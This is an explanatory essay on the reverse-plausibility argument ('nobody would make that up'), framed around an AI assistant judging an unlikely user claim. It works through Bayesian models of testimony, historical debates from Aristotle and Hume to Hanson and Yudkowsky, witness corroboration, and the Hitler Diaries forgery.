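# Should an AI treat a claim's implausibility as evidence that it is true?

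## The argument that a liar would say something more believable

People who tell an unlikely story sometimes defend it by pointing out how unlikely it is. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant for help with an insurance claim because a meteorite, she says, came through her garage roof overnight. She adds that nobody would invent such a thing, and that she would have blamed a storm if she were lying to get the insurer's money. The assistant cannot see the garage, so it has to decide how far to believe her based on her message and what it knows about meteorites, storms and people.

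Her defence is the reverse-plausibility argument, which holds that an unlikely claim is probably true because a liar would have said something more believable. The argument has some force, since most liars want to be believed and a storm is a more believable lie than a meteorite. But a user who says he met a ghost, or that he has a machine that runs forever without fuel, can make the same argument, and it would be odd if the less likely story were always more credible. So the argument must depend on something besides how unlikely the story is, which we can identify with a little arithmetic.

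### Aristotle's version and Tertullian's

The argument is at least as old as the fourth century BC. Aristotle, in *Rhetoric*, lists it among the lines a speaker may take in court or in an assembly, in a passage that scholars cite as 2.23.22. It concerns things that people suppose to have happened although they seem incredible. Aristotle gives the speaker a modest conclusion and a bold one. The modest one is that people could not have believed such things "if they had not been true or nearly true". The bold one is that the things are more likely to be true *because* they are incredible, and the reasoning for it goes like this:

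1. Whatever people believe is either a fact or something probable.
2. People believe this thing, and it is not probable.
3. Therefore it is a fact.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is weak because it ignores the common case in which someone believes a claim that is both improbable and false.

Aristotle illustrates the argument with a speech by Androcles, an Athenian who told his audience that the laws needed a law to correct them. When they tried to shout him down, he answered that fish need salt, incredible as that seems for creatures reared in salt water, and that olive-cakes need oil, though olives produce it. This is a good retort but a poor example of the argument, because his listeners could check for themselves that fish need salt and did not have to infer it from anyone's belief. He showed that some odd-sounding claims are true, but not that a claim's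 oddness is a reason to think it true.

Aristotle's case also differs from the user's. Aristotle starts from something people already believe, so a number of listeners have presumably accepted the story, including some who might have been able to tell if it were false. The meteorite story is one person's word, typed to an AI, and nobody has accepted it yet.

One chapter later in Book 2, which the Internet Classics Archive has in full in English, Aristotle condemns a close relative of this argument. A weak man on trial for assault can say that he was unlikely to attack anyone. A strong man can say that he was unlikely to do it too, because he knew people would suspect him. Aristotle accepts the weak man's probability as genuine and calls the strong man's spurious. The strong man argues that a guilty person would have avoided looking this guilty, much as the user argues that a liar would have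 avoided sounding this false. Both arguments also encourage the behavior they are meant to rule out, since strong men lose their reason to hold back if juries accept the plea, and liars gain a reason to be incredible if listeners give credit for it.

The argument's most famous slogan comes from Tertullian, a Christian writer in Roman Africa around the start of the third century. In an attack on Marcion, who held that Christ's body was a kind of phantom, Tertullian wrote that the death of the Son of God is credible because it is silly (*ineptum*). He then wrote of Christ's burial and resurrection, *certum est, quia impossibile*, "it is certain, because it is impossible". Most people know the line as *credo quia absurdum*, "I believe because it is absurd", which he never wrote. Harrison (2017), in *I Believe Because it is Absurd*, traces the misquotation to seventeenth-century England, where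 "I believe because it is impossible" became the usual form, and then to Voltaire, who changed "impossible" to "absurd" and credited the saying to Augustine.

Moffatt (1916), in *Aristotle and Tertullian*, set the two passages side by side and pointed out that Aristotle's reasoning would justify Tertullian's paradox. A writer whom critics took for an enemy of reason had therefore said something close to what a "cool philosopher" recommends to lawyers. Sider (1980), in *Credo Quia Absurdum?*, built on this. Tertullian needed the senses to be trustworthy, since his whole case was that Christ's flesh was what it looked like, and his opponent Marcion prided himself on logic. A sudden attack on reason in the middle of that dispute would make little sense, so Sider takes the paradox as an argument from probability: some stories are so improbable that it is reasonable to believe them. *Absurdities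 impossible to invent* (2020) agrees with both and finds similar arguments in Augustine and in Minucius Felix, another early Christian author. In *City of God*, Augustine observes that the world has come to believe that Christ's earthly body rose to heaven, and that if this is incredible, it is also incredible that people believed it.

Other readers doubt that Tertullian was making this argument. On the Tertullian Project's *De carne Christi* page, Roger Pearse notes that both sides of the dispute considered themselves followers of Christ, so there was no need to prove that the resurrection happened. On Pearse's reading, the paradox is about shame and worldly convention, and "impossible" may mean something closer to "unthinkable for a god". The next lines fit this reading. In the older English translation hosted by the Bibliothek der Kirchenväter, Tertullian asks how any of it could be true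 of Christ if he had no real flesh to crucify and bury. Søes (2024), in *Credible because it is silly*, thinks the parallel with Aristotle does not explain what Tertullian wanted to convey, and adds that Moffatt admitted as much. This slightly overstates Moffatt's concession, which was that the resemblance might be a coincidence. Still, Pearse and Søes seem to have the stronger case, and it is safer to cite Tertullian as the source of a motto than as someone who used the argument.

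Moffatt thought the argument was bad, though admirers of his note tend to overlook this. Writing in the middle of the First World War, he objected to it, "especially in these days of war-rumours", and remarked that there are better proofs that something happened than how hard it is to believe. Aristotle's opening premise leaves out rumours, which people believe and pass on even though many are neither true nor likely. Moffatt also identified the argument's hidden assumption, that however improbable the event, it is "more improbable still" that someone invented it. Whether this comparison favours the teller depends on how large the two probabilities are.

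### Bayes's rule

The standard tool for such comparisons is Bayes's rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability. Four quantities go into it here.

The *prior probability* is how likely the claim was before anyone reported it. The *report* is the fact that someone made the claim. When a user types that a meteorite hit the garage, the meteorite strike is the claim, and the user's typing it is the report. The assistant can be sure of the report but unsure of the claim. The *false-report rate* is how likely the report would be, for whatever reason, if the claim were false. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by the false-report rate. The *posterior probability* is how likely the claim is given the report.

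The rule is simplest in odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so that 50% is odds of 1, and one in 100 is odds of 1 to 99. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a claim is true of 100 out of 10,000 users. If half of those 100 report it, and 5% of the other 9,900 report it falsely, there will be 50 true reports and 495 false ones. The odds that a given report is true are therefore 50 to 495, or about 0.1, which is a probability of roughly 9%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since the likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.05 = 10, and multiplying it by the prior odds of 1/99 gives about 0.1.

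The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* works through the same calculation for a medical test, where the prior is the share of the population with the disease and the false-report rate is the rate of false alarms. The comparison is useful because a positive test clearly doesn't settle the matter when the disease is rare enough. A person's word is a test of this sort, and the reverse-plausibility argument oddly suggests that the test gets better as the disease gets rarer.

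### Three things the argument might mean

"Nobody would make that up" can stand for at least three different propositions, and people slide between them:

1. The report is some evidence for the claim.
2. The less likely the claim, the stronger the report is as evidence.
3. The less likely the claim, the more likely it is to be true, once someone has reported it.

Aristotle's bold conclusion is the last of these. The user with the meteorite is probably drawing the same conclusion, or at least wants the assistant to draw it. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, have argued over how much a bare report of something extraordinary can prove. Historians apply a related idea, the criterion of embarrassment, to details that a witness had reason to hide.

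A report is evidence for a claim only if people are more likely to make it when the claim is true than when it is false, which means the likelihood ratio is above 1. Most sincere-sounding reports meet this condition, but some don't. Suppose one real spy in 10,000 would tell a chatbot about the job, while one ordinary person in 1,000 would claim to be a spy for fun. The likelihood ratio is then 0.1, so a user's claim to be a spy is evidence that he isn't one.

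The other two propositions compare claims with each other, so they depend on how the false-report rate changes as claims get less likely. A toy model makes this exact. Let the prior probability be p. Let the chance of a report, if the claim is true, be 0.5 whatever the claim. And let the false-report rate be

0.05 × p^k

where k measures how strongly improbability puts off the people who make false reports. With k = 0 it does not put them off at all, and they will say a wild thing as readily as a tame one. With k = 1, a claim that is a hundred times less likely draws a hundred times fewer false reports. With k = 0.5 the same step cuts false reports only tenfold, and with k = 1.5 it cuts them a thousandfold.

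The likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.05 × p^k, which comes to 10 / p^k. For small p the prior odds are very nearly p itself. Multiplying the two gives

posterior odds ≈ 10 × p^(1 − k)

Here are the results for a mildly unlikely claim, with a prior of one in 100, and a very unlikely one, with a prior of one in a million.

| k | Likelihood ratio, prior 1/100 | Likelihood ratio, prior 1/1,000,000 | Posterior odds, prior 1/100 | Posterior odds, prior 1/1,000,000 |
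|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 10,000 | 10,000,000,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

The row for k = 0.5 shows where intuition goes wrong. The liar's reluctance to tell wild stories makes a report of the million-to-one event a hundred times stronger as evidence than a report of the hundred-to-one event. But the million-to-one event was ten thousand times less likely to begin with, so it is still far less likely to have happened. Its posterior odds are 0.01, or about a 1% chance, compared with an even chance for the hundred-to-one event. Liars do avoid wild stories, but that alone doesn't justify believing the wild story more than the tame one.

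At k = 1 the two effects cancel, and the listener should give both claims the same probability, about 91%. Aristotle's bold conclusion holds only when k is greater than 1. At k = 1.5, for example, the posterior odds rise from 100 to 10,000 as the claim gets less likely.

This doesn't depend on the toy formula. If people report both events equally often when they happen, a report is stronger evidence for the less likely claim whenever false reports of it are rarer. But the less likely claim ends up more probable than the likelier one only if false reports of it are rarer by a larger factor than the event itself. If meteorites through roofs are 10,000 times rarer than storm damage, people must falsely report meteorites more than 10,000 times less often than they falsely report storms.

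This condition is demanding. In the k = 1.5 row, the false-report rate for the million-to-one claim is one in 20 billion, so if everyone alive had the chance to make the claim falsely, probably no one would. Even k = 1 requires a rate of one in 20 million. If k = 1.5 also held for less likely claims, a stranger's word alone would put the odds that a one-in-a-trillion claim is true at ten million to one. A listener who reasoned this way would be easiest to fool with the most outrageous story, and once people learned this, they would tell more such stories and k would soon fall.

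A claim can be worth believing without being more believable than a tamer one. For it to be more likely true than false, the false-report rate must be below about half the prior probability, because only half of the true cases lead to a report. This quantifies Moffatt's "more improbable still". For a one-in-a-million event, fewer than one person in two million must be willing to claim it falsely.

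The model favors the teller by keeping the chance of a true report at 0.5 for every claim. People who have seen something incredible may well keep it to themselves for fear of ridicule. If they do, the likelihood ratio for the wilder claim drops, and k has to be even higher to compensate.

### False reports without liars

So far the model has grouped all false reports together, but they need not be lies. The user may have found a hole in the roof and a dark lump on the floor and drawn the wrong conclusion. She may also be joking, testing what the assistant will believe, or suffering from a delusion. Her remark that a liar would have said "storm" applies only to someone trying to choose the most convincing story. Someone who makes an honest mistake doesn't choose the story for its plausibility, and someone testing a chatbot may prefer an implausible one.

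Adding a small rate of honest error to the model greatly weakens the argument. Suppose the liars stay at k = 1.5, the setting most favourable to the argument, but one person in 10,000 for whom the claim is false makes it anyway by mistake, however unlikely the claim is. For the hundred-to-one claim, the false-report rate is now 0.00005 from liars plus 0.0001 from mistakes, and the posterior odds fall from 100 to about 33. For the million-to-one claim, practically all false reports now come from mistakes. The likelihood ratio falls from ten billion to 5,000, and the posterior odds fall from 10,000 to 0.005, or about one chance in 200 that the claim is true. The million-to-one claim is again much less likely to be true than the hundred-to-one claim.

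One in 200 is still much higher than one in a million, so the assistant would be wrong to treat the user's message as worthless, or to conclude from it that the meteorite fell. With a mistake rate of one in 10,000, the likelihood ratio can never exceed 5,000, however unlikely a liar would be to tell this story. A single person's word therefore cannot make a claim more likely than not if its prior was below about one in 5,000. Accepting a claim less likely than that requires further evidence, such as someone examining the rock.

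## What one witness and two witnesses can show

In 2007 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated a saying that the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous, "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence." Hanson replied that an extraordinary claim is already extraordinary evidence, because people seldom make one without good reason to think it true.

A death in the family is the easy case for him. Suppose one colleague in 1,000 has lost a close relative in a freak accident this month, half of those would mention it, and one colleague in 100,000 would make it up. The likelihood ratio is then 50,000, and the odds that a colleague who reports such a death is telling the truth are about 50 to 1, which is high enough to justify the usual practice of believing them without proof.

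Yudkowsky accepted the point and changed the example to coffee that violates a conservation law, such as by heating itself without a source of energy. He thought people were less likely to lie about this than about dead relatives, and had never heard of anyone doing it, so the report is stronger evidence than the report of a death. But the prior is also much lower. He wrote that extraordinary claims are always extraordinary evidence, but "sometimes they are not extraordinary enough". Suppose only one person in a billion would falsely report such coffee, and the prior is one in 10^20. The likelihood ratio is then 500 million, but the posterior odds are still only about five in a trillion. He thought that in general, as claims become less plausible, their strength as evidence grows much more slowly than their prior probability falls, which means a k well below 1 in the previous section's model.

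Part of the disagreement is about what "extraordinary evidence" means. The LessWrong wiki entry *extraordinary evidence* reserves the phrase for evidence that turns a highly unlikely event into a likely one. By that definition, the report about the coffee isn't extraordinary evidence. Hanson and Yudkowsky used the phrase more loosely, for a report with a very high likelihood ratio.

### A hundred coin flips

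Coin flips look like a counterexample to Yudkowsky. If someone flips a fair coin 100 times and reads out the result, that sequence had a prior probability of 2^-100, or about one in 10^30, which is far below the figure for the coffee. Yet a listener who thinks she is careful will believe her.

The reason is that there are so many ways to be wrong. If she reports the true sequence half the time and otherwise names a wrong one at random, her errors are spread over nearly 2^100 wrong sequences, so the chance that she falsely reports this particular one is about 0.5 × 2^-100. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2^100, which cancels the prior and leaves even odds. The posterior probability equals her accuracy, however long the sequence is. It is 50% here and would be 95% if she got the sequence right 95% of the time.

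A report of 100 heads in a row is much weaker evidence than a report of a jumbled sequence, though each sequence has the same prior. People who are inventing a sequence or joking are much more likely to say "all heads" than to give any particular jumbled sequence. If one false reporter in 1,000 would say it, the false-report rate is 0.0005, the likelihood ratio is only 1,000, and the posterior odds are about one in 10^27. Even someone who watched the coin land heads 100 times should suspect a two-headed coin before accepting that a fair coin did this.

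Names work like the jumbled sequence. Mark Xu puts the prior odds that a given person has his name at a generous one to a million. After he introduces himself, most people would accept a bet at 20 to 1 that his driver's licence shows the same name. If those odds are right, his two words had a likelihood ratio of 20 million, or about 24 bits of evidence (each bit doubles the odds). Readers of his post objected that this figure obscures what matters, the chance of bad faith. One said he would have been suspicious if Xu had given his name as Lee Kuan Yew, the former prime minister of Singapore. Another imagined that one person in 1,000 is an identity thief with a perfect forged licence, in which case no licence could make anyone more than 99.9% sure. The arithmetic still holds, but the objections show that raising a claim from one in a million to quite likely is easier than raising it from quite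 likely to nearly certain.

### Low priors or high false-report rates

Yudkowsky and Hanson both accepted Bayes's rule, so given the same inputs they would have reached the same posterior. They disagreed about when the proverb applies. Yudkowsky held that people should invoke it when the prior is unusually low, while Hanson held that it fits when the false-report rate is unusually high. Hanson was thinking mainly of the many ways people come to make dramatic claims on too little evidence, rather than of lying.

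Yudkowsky's examples separate doubt about a source from doubt about a claim. When industry-funded studies keep reaching the conclusions that industry would like, people object to the source by saying that he who pays the piper calls the tune. When a paper reports that human beings can predict a light driven by random thermal noise, people quote Sagan's proverb, and they would do so no matter who had paid for the study. Arbital's *Extraordinary claims*, an explanatory web page, makes the same distinction with the example of a stranger who offers to rent out his New York apartment. He may be running a scam, so his word is weak evidence, but owning an apartment in New York is not extraordinary. The would-be tenant needs better evidence than the stranger's word, but ordinary evidence is enough.

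The coin flips, however, favour Hanson. Their prior is extremely low, yet nobody demands extraordinary evidence for them. So a low prior isn't enough to make the proverb apply, and the apartment shows that a high false-report rate isn't enough either. The proverb applies when the prior is low *and the false-report rate has not fallen with it*, as with the coffee and the 100 heads but not the jumbled sequence.

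Hanson tried to settle the matter mathematically in a follow-up post, *A Model of Extraordinary Claims*. He imagined someone who has a noisy signal of how large the next disaster will be and gains attention by predicting a bigger one. A rational listener should expect a smaller disaster than the one predicted, for two reasons. The claimant has an incentive to exaggerate, and because large disasters are rarer than small ones, the signal is more likely to have overstated a smaller disaster than understated a larger one. Hanson suspected that the correction for exaggeration matters more in practice, though he said he had not shown this. In his model, the size of the total correction doesn't depend on how unlikely the predicted disaster was.

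That last result, which seems to favor people with wild stories, follows from Hanson's assumptions about error. Everyone in his model has a real signal, and large errors are extremely rare, so a person who predicts something enormous almost certainly saw something big. Nobody in the model is delusional or testing what the listener will believe, and adding a few such people would be enough to bring back Yudkowsky's "sometimes".

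### Hume on miracles and Price on lotteries

The same dispute arose in the eighteenth century over miracles. In "Of Miracles" (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume defined a miracle as a violation of the laws of nature, and held that uniform experience is the strongest evidence against one that experience can give. If someone told him of a dead man restored to life, he would ask whether it was more probable that the person was lying or deceived, or that the event had happened, and would "always reject the greater miracle".

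This rule is sound for one witness, and it is close to the comparison Moffatt made in 1916. But Hume went on to treat it as a test that testimony to a miracle would never pass in practice. McGrew, in *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, cites Rodney Holder and John Earman, who used Bayes's rule to show that this doesn't follow. A high enough likelihood ratio will outweigh any prior above zero, however small.

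Richard Price, the minister who had prepared Bayes's essay for publication, answered Hume with a more everyday example in 1767. He pointed out that people believe a newspaper when it prints the number of a winning lottery ticket, although the odds against that ticket were immense. If a low prior were enough reason to reject testimony, nobody could learn the result of a lottery from a newspaper.

Price was right about lotteries for the same reason that applies to the coins. In a lottery with a million tickets, a newspaper that prints the right number 99 times in 100 spreads its errors across 999,999 wrong numbers. It will falsely print any given number only about once in 100 million draws, so the reader can be 99% sure of the number he sees. When a neighbour says that *his own* ticket won, the prior is again one in a million, but false reports cluster on that claim, because a man who lies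 or jokes about the lottery will usually say that he won it himself. If one losing ticket-holder in 10,000 would say so, and half of real winners would, the chance that he won is about one in 200.

Miracles seem to be like the case of the neighbour, because made-up and mistaken stories about the supernatural cluster around healings, apparitions and the dead coming back, rather than spreading evenly over everything that could conceivably happen. Price's objection therefore defeats the argument that relies on a low prior alone, but Hume can still argue that false reports of miracles are common. Hume also thought that looking into each case was a waste of time. He asked the clergyman Hugh Blair whether a sensible man would "run after every silly tale of witches or hobgoblins or fairies".

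If one person's word isn't enough, the obvious remedy is to find more witnesses. If each witness multiplies the odds by 100, six witnesses bring a one-in-a-trillion claim to even odds. This is the serious answer to Hume, and it depends entirely on the witnesses being independent.

### Two witnesses who agree

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made the strongest claim for agreement between witnesses, in work that includes Cohen (1976), *How Can One Testimony Corroborate Another?* As his critics read him, he held that when two witnesses say the same thing, the less likely it was beforehand, the more likely it is afterwards. On that reading, his view extends Aristotle's bold conclusion from one witness to two.

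A small model shows what the second witness does. A question has n possible answers, all equally likely, such as which of n people in a police line-up committed the crime. Each witness knows the truth half the time and otherwise picks an answer at random, which will sometimes be the right one. Take the chance that a witness names number 1. If number 1 did it, this is 1/2 + 1/(2n). If someone else did, the witness can only have guessed, so it is 1/(2n). Dividing gives a likelihood ratio of n + 1. The prior odds that number 1 did it are 1 to n − 1, so:

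posterior odds after one witness = (n + 1) / (n − 1)

posterior odds after two independent witnesses who agree = (n + 1)² / (n − 1)

The table converts these odds to probabilities. The last column changes one assumption by giving the second witness a 10% chance of repeating whatever the first one said.

| Possible answers (n) | One witness | Two independent witnesses | Two witnesses, 10% chance of copying |
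|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.877 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.889 | 0.848 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.931 | 0.834 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.990 | 0.844 |

With one witness, a less likely answer is never more credible. The probability that the answer is true starts at 0.75 and falls towards one half, the chance that the witness knew. With two independent witnesses, it dips slightly at n = 3 and then climbs to 0.990, because the chance that two guessers both say "number 1" is 1/n², which falls faster than the prior of 1/n. In terms of the earlier model, one guesser has k = 1 and a pair has k = 2. A single liar's preference for plausible stories could hardly raise k above 1, but a second independent witness does so even if neither witness favours plausible answers.

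Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, call this pattern "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. In a later survey, *Bayesian Epistemology*, Hartmann and Sprenger (2010) use the same line-up and are more cautious. They say that most people find agreement more convincing with 100 suspects than with two, because a chance match is much rarer. They then point out that the prior for number 1 falls as well, and conclude that the posterior falls with it, so that the coincidence is too odd to be true. Under the assumptions used here, the posterior falls only when the number of suspects rises from two to three. The result depends on which falls faster, the prior or the probability of a chance match.

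Erik Olsson, a philosopher at Lund University, had attacked Cohen's thesis in 2002. He argued that it isn't generally valid, and that in the most straightforward case a lower prior means a lower posterior. He did find some truth in it for special circumstances in which the agreement itself is surprising. The line-up is such a case, but a small change reverses the result. Suppose the police ask each witness only whether it was number 1, and a witness who doesn't know says yes half the time. The likelihood ratio for each yes is now 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, however many suspects there are, so two yes answers multiply the odds by nine. With two suspects the probability is again 0.90, but with 100 it is about 0.083. The result changes because adding suspects no longer makes guessers less likely to agree.

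In *Too odd (not) to be true?*, Bovens, Fitelson and colleagues (2002) defended Cohen. They doubted that he had meant anything as sweeping as the thesis Olsson attributed to him. They also objected that Cohen was writing about independent witnesses, whereas the witnesses in Olsson's model were not independent in the standard sense. For witnesses who were, they found considerable truth in the thesis. The dispute was also about whether less probable information is more strongly corroborated, which is different from whether it ends up more probable. They replied that Olsson's argument worked for one measure of corroboration but failed for others. Olsson answered that they had improved his model significantly but had not successfully defended Cohen.

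Readers can still disagree about what Cohen meant, but there is less room for dispute about the mathematics. His thesis holds when people who don't know the truth give many different answers, and fails when something draws them to the same one.

People who are guessing may be drawn to an answer because it is plausible or because it is famous. In the open question with 100 possible answers, suppose one answer is so popular that people who are guessing give it half the time. The false-report rate for that answer is 0.25, as in the yes-or-no case, and if two witnesses agree on it, its probability is about 0.083. It would take five such witnesses to make it more likely than not. If the two agree on one of the 99 unpopular answers instead, the probability is 0.998. So a listener should ask how readily people who knew nothing would have come up with the same answer. A very improbable answer, such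 as a ghost or 100 heads in a row, can be the first one that comes to everyone's mind.

### When two reports count as one

Copying weakens the evidence from agreement even more than a popular answer does. If the second witness always repeats the first, the second report adds nothing, and the probability at n = 100 stays at 0.505. The last column of the table shows that even a 10% chance of copying removes the advantage of the odd answer, making the probability slightly lower at n = 100 than at n = 2. Making the answer even odder doesn't help. As n grows, the probability levels off at about 0.846, because almost all false agreement then comes from copying, which is no rarer for strange answers than for ordinary ones. Honest mistakes limit the probability in the same way when there is only one witness.

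Reposts on social media are an extreme case. When a thousand accounts share one message, the claim still has one witness, because the reposts show only that a thousand people wanted to share it or that somebody controls a lot of accounts. If a user shows an assistant five web pages with the same story, they count as five witnesses only if the story on each page came from a different source. Pages that share a distinctive phrase or an error probably have a common source.

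A user who repeats a claim adds little evidence for it. Someone who sincerely believes that a meteorite hit her garage will say so again when the assistant expresses doubt, whether she is right or mistaken, and so will most people who are lying. The second statement is about equally likely in all three cases, so its likelihood ratio is near 1. It may rule out a typing error or a joke, but ten repetitions rule out little more than one does.

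Copies of one AI model aren't independent witnesses either. They have the same training data and parameters, so a mistake in one is present in the others. If a chatbot endorses a claim and the user asks again in a new window, the wording may change, because these systems pick their words partly at random, but any mistake the model has learned will be there both times. Models from different companies are a better check, but they were trained on much of the same text, and the user may bias them in the same way by asking them all the same leading question.

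When one person tells several different stories, each new story can also make the others less believable. The philosopher Robert Fogelin, defending Hume, described a man named Henry who says he met Woody Allen in a bookstore, sat next to Desmond Tutu on a plane and got stuck in an elevator with Cindy Crawford. Each story is believable by itself, but as they pile up, Henry's friends stop believing any of them. Fogelin concluded that when a story is improbable enough, listeners should use a "reverse method" and lower their opinion of the witness, and that they should treat reports of miracles the same way.

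McGrew worked through the probabilities and disagreed. She gives each meeting a prior of 1%, and gives the same prior to Henry being a liar, a label that also covers practical jokers and philosophers testing people's credulity. Henry tells a given story with probability 0.8 if it happened or if he is a liar, and never otherwise. After one story, the probability that the meeting happened and the probability that Henry is a liar both rise from 1% to about 50%. Both can rise because the story rules out the possibility that Henry is honest and met nobody. After a second story, the probability that he is a liar rises to 99%, and the probability that the first meeting happened drops to 2%, because the second story is further evidence that Henry makes things up but not that the first meeting happened.

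So Fogelin was wrong to think that improbability alone justified disbelief, and McGrew is right that a single report still counts in an event's favour, however improbable the event. But the event may remain very unlikely. If the prior of the first meeting is lowered to one in a million and her other numbers stay the same, Henry's story makes the meeting 100 times more likely, but that raises its probability to only one in 10,000, and the probability that he is lying is 99.99%. Fogelin's advice to disbelieve the story was therefore correct here, although his explanation was wrong.

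### How a claim changes trust in the person who makes it

The example of Henry shows that a source's reliability affects how believable a claim is, and that the claim's plausibility affects how reliable the source seems. A simple version of the idea, due to Bovens and Hartmann, assumes that a source is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and no more informative than a coin flip. Suppose the listener thinks the two equally likely, and the source asserts something that had a 10% chance of being true. The probability of the claim rises to 25%, and the probability that the source is reliable falls from 50% to about 17%. If the claim had started at 90%, the probability that the source is reliable would have risen to 64%. A listener who follows Bayes's rule thus becomes more inclined to believe an unlikely claim while trusting its source less.

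In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) tested whether people reason like this. They compared Bovens and Hartmann's model with one that Olsson, a co-author of the paper, had developed with Staffan Angere. In Olsson and Angere's model, a source can be worse than random, in which case its assertion is a reason to believe the opposite. Many people would treat a used-car dealer's praise of one car over another this way.

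In one experiment, 131 people, recruited largely through university mailing lists in Sweden, rated a source's reliability from 0 to 10, read a claim from that source, and then rated it again. For example, a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict might say that the best remedy for a severe cough is plenty to drink, or that it is valium. Expected claims raised the source's rating by an average of 0.45 points, and unexpected ones lowered it by 1.12. In a companion experiment, 99 people rated how convincing the claims were. A reliable source raised these ratings by 1.84 points, and an unreliable one lowered them by 0.72. The drop fits Olsson and Angere's model better than the coin-flipping one.

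The team repeated both experiments with 79 people each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Most of the results held up, and unreliable sources hurt their own claims even more than before, by 1.73 points. The exception was the result that matters most here, the effect of unexpected claims on trust in the source. They lowered trust by only 0.2 points, with credible values from a drop of 0.64 to a rise of 0.22, so it's unclear whether there was any effect.

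A further experiment, with 416 people, tested the question less directly, without mentioning reliability. Participants imagined overhearing Michael, the nurse, recommend either fluids or valium to someone else. Michael then told them that a new medicine called Fluentem can prevent heart attacks and strokes, and they rated how convincing this was. Across several stories of this kind, people who had first heard an unexpected claim rated the later one 0.64 points lower than people who had first heard an expected claim. A control group that heard only the later claim rated it 0.56 points higher than the people who had first heard an unexpected claim, but this difference did not meet the standard Collins and colleagues had set for a clear effect.

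The experiments are fair evidence that people lose some trust in a source that makes an odd claim, and that this loss carries over to what the source says next. The effects are modest, and one of the three tests was inconclusive. None of them found that listeners trust a person more for saying something hard to believe, which is the effect people rely on when they say "nobody would make that up." But nobody in these stories had anything to lose by recommending valium, so the experiments don't show how people respond when an odd claim is also embarrassing or expensive to make.

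The participants marked sources down for claims that seemed unlikely to them, without knowing that the claims were false. Collins and colleagues warn that this can drive groups apart, as each side comes to distrust the other for saying things it doesn't expect. Marking a source down is consistent with Bayes's rule, but the size of the markdown depends on the listener's own prior. When that prior is badly wrong, a truthful witness loses credibility for an accurate report, and the listener will then give too little weight to the witness's later reports, including any that might have corrected the mistake.

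## The Hitler Diaries, a forgery thought too large to be one

In April 1983 the West German news magazine Stern announced that it had found some sixty volumes of Adolf Hitler's private diaries. Historians had good reason to doubt that Hitler kept a diary, but several of them found it even harder to believe that anyone would forge so much of one. This is a version of the reverse-plausibility argument, in which an unlikely claim seems true because a liar would have said something more likely. Here, the diaries seemed genuine because a forger would have written less.

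### How Stern bought the diaries

The forger was Konrad Kujau, a dealer in Nazi memorabilia in Stuttgart with a record of petty crime. In the 1970s he forged a single diary and lent it to a collector, who showed it to Gerd Heidemann, a Stern reporter so taken with the Nazi period that he had bought Hermann Göring's yacht. Kujau based his story about the diaries on a real plane crash. In April 1945 a plane carrying some of Hitler's belongings out of Berlin crashed near the Czech border, and Hitler's pilot later described how upset Hitler was at the loss. Kujau, using the name Fischer, told Heidemann that villagers had saved the diaries from the wreck and that his brother, an East German general, was smuggling them west.

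Deliveries began in February 1981. Stern's parent company gave Heidemann suitcases of cash, and he passed some of it to Kujau and kept much of it. German History in Documents and Images' *Stern Presents Hitler's Diaries (April 1983)* puts the total at 9.3 million marks, or about $4 million, for 62 volumes.

On 8 April 1983 Hugh Trevor-Roper flew to Zurich to inspect the diaries in a bank. He had investigated Hitler's death for British intelligence, and he was a director of Times Newspapers, which was thinking of buying the British rights. According to the journalist Robert Harris, in *Selling Hitler*, he was almost certain when he landed that he had wasted a journey. Then he saw 58 volumes in a stack more than two feet high, along with paintings, other papers and a helmet, and was "staggered" by the scale. Stern's representatives also answered his questions with false assurances. Two weeks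 later he wrote in The Times that he was satisfied the documents were authentic.

He had changed his mind by 25 April, when Stern presented the diaries to the press in Hamburg. He now said he had misunderstood Stern's account of how the papers got from the plane to the magazine. On television the next evening, he said people should regard the documents as forgeries unless someone proved them genuine. On 6 May the West German Federal Archives announced that the diaries were fakes. Kujau confessed later that month, and in 1985 a Hamburg court sent him and Heidemann to prison for about four and a half years each.

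In *The last lies of Hitler*, the British historian Timothy Garton Ash (1983) reported from Hamburg while the diaries' authenticity was still in question. He listed three supports for Stern's case: handwriting reports and some tests of the paper; the opinions of Trevor-Roper and the American historian Gerhard Weinberg; and, "perhaps most powerfully", the "seeming impossibility" of a perfect forgery on such a scale. Trevor-Roper later recalled asking himself who "would forge sixty volumes when six would have served his purpose", and Weinberg too found it hard to believe that anyone would forge so many pages by hand.

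David Irving, a writer who had waved photocopied forgeries at the press conference to discredit Stern, declared the diaries genuine within a week. Harris thinks Irving enjoyed the publicity and hoped the diaries would support his claim that Hitler did not know of the Holocaust, but adds that the quantity of material had also shaken him.

### When effort is evidence

Effort can be good evidence of honesty, and economists and biologists have worked out when it is. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described employers who cannot tell able applicants from less able ones. Suppose an able worker is worth 2 units to an employer and a less able one is worth 1. A year of study costs an able person half a unit and a less able person, who finds it harder, a whole unit. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has studied for at least y years, and 1 to everyone else.

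Studying therefore raises anyone's pay by 1. It costs a less able applicant y, so he won't study if y is more than 1. It costs an able applicant y/2, so she will study as long as y is less than 2. If the employer asks for a year and a half, only able people will study, and the qualification identifies them even if they learned nothing useful. But if a year of study cost both groups the same, no value of y would separate them, because either everyone would find it worthwhile or nobody would.

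The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed something similar for animals in 1975. A peacock's tail is heavy and conspicuous, and a healthy bird can survive with one that would get a weak bird killed. Females who prefer large tails therefore tend to find healthy mates.

A *costly signal* in this sense is a sign that is informative because it costs a deceiver more than it costs an honest person. An expensive sign can still prove nothing if deceivers can afford it as easily as anyone else or if it earns them more than they spend.

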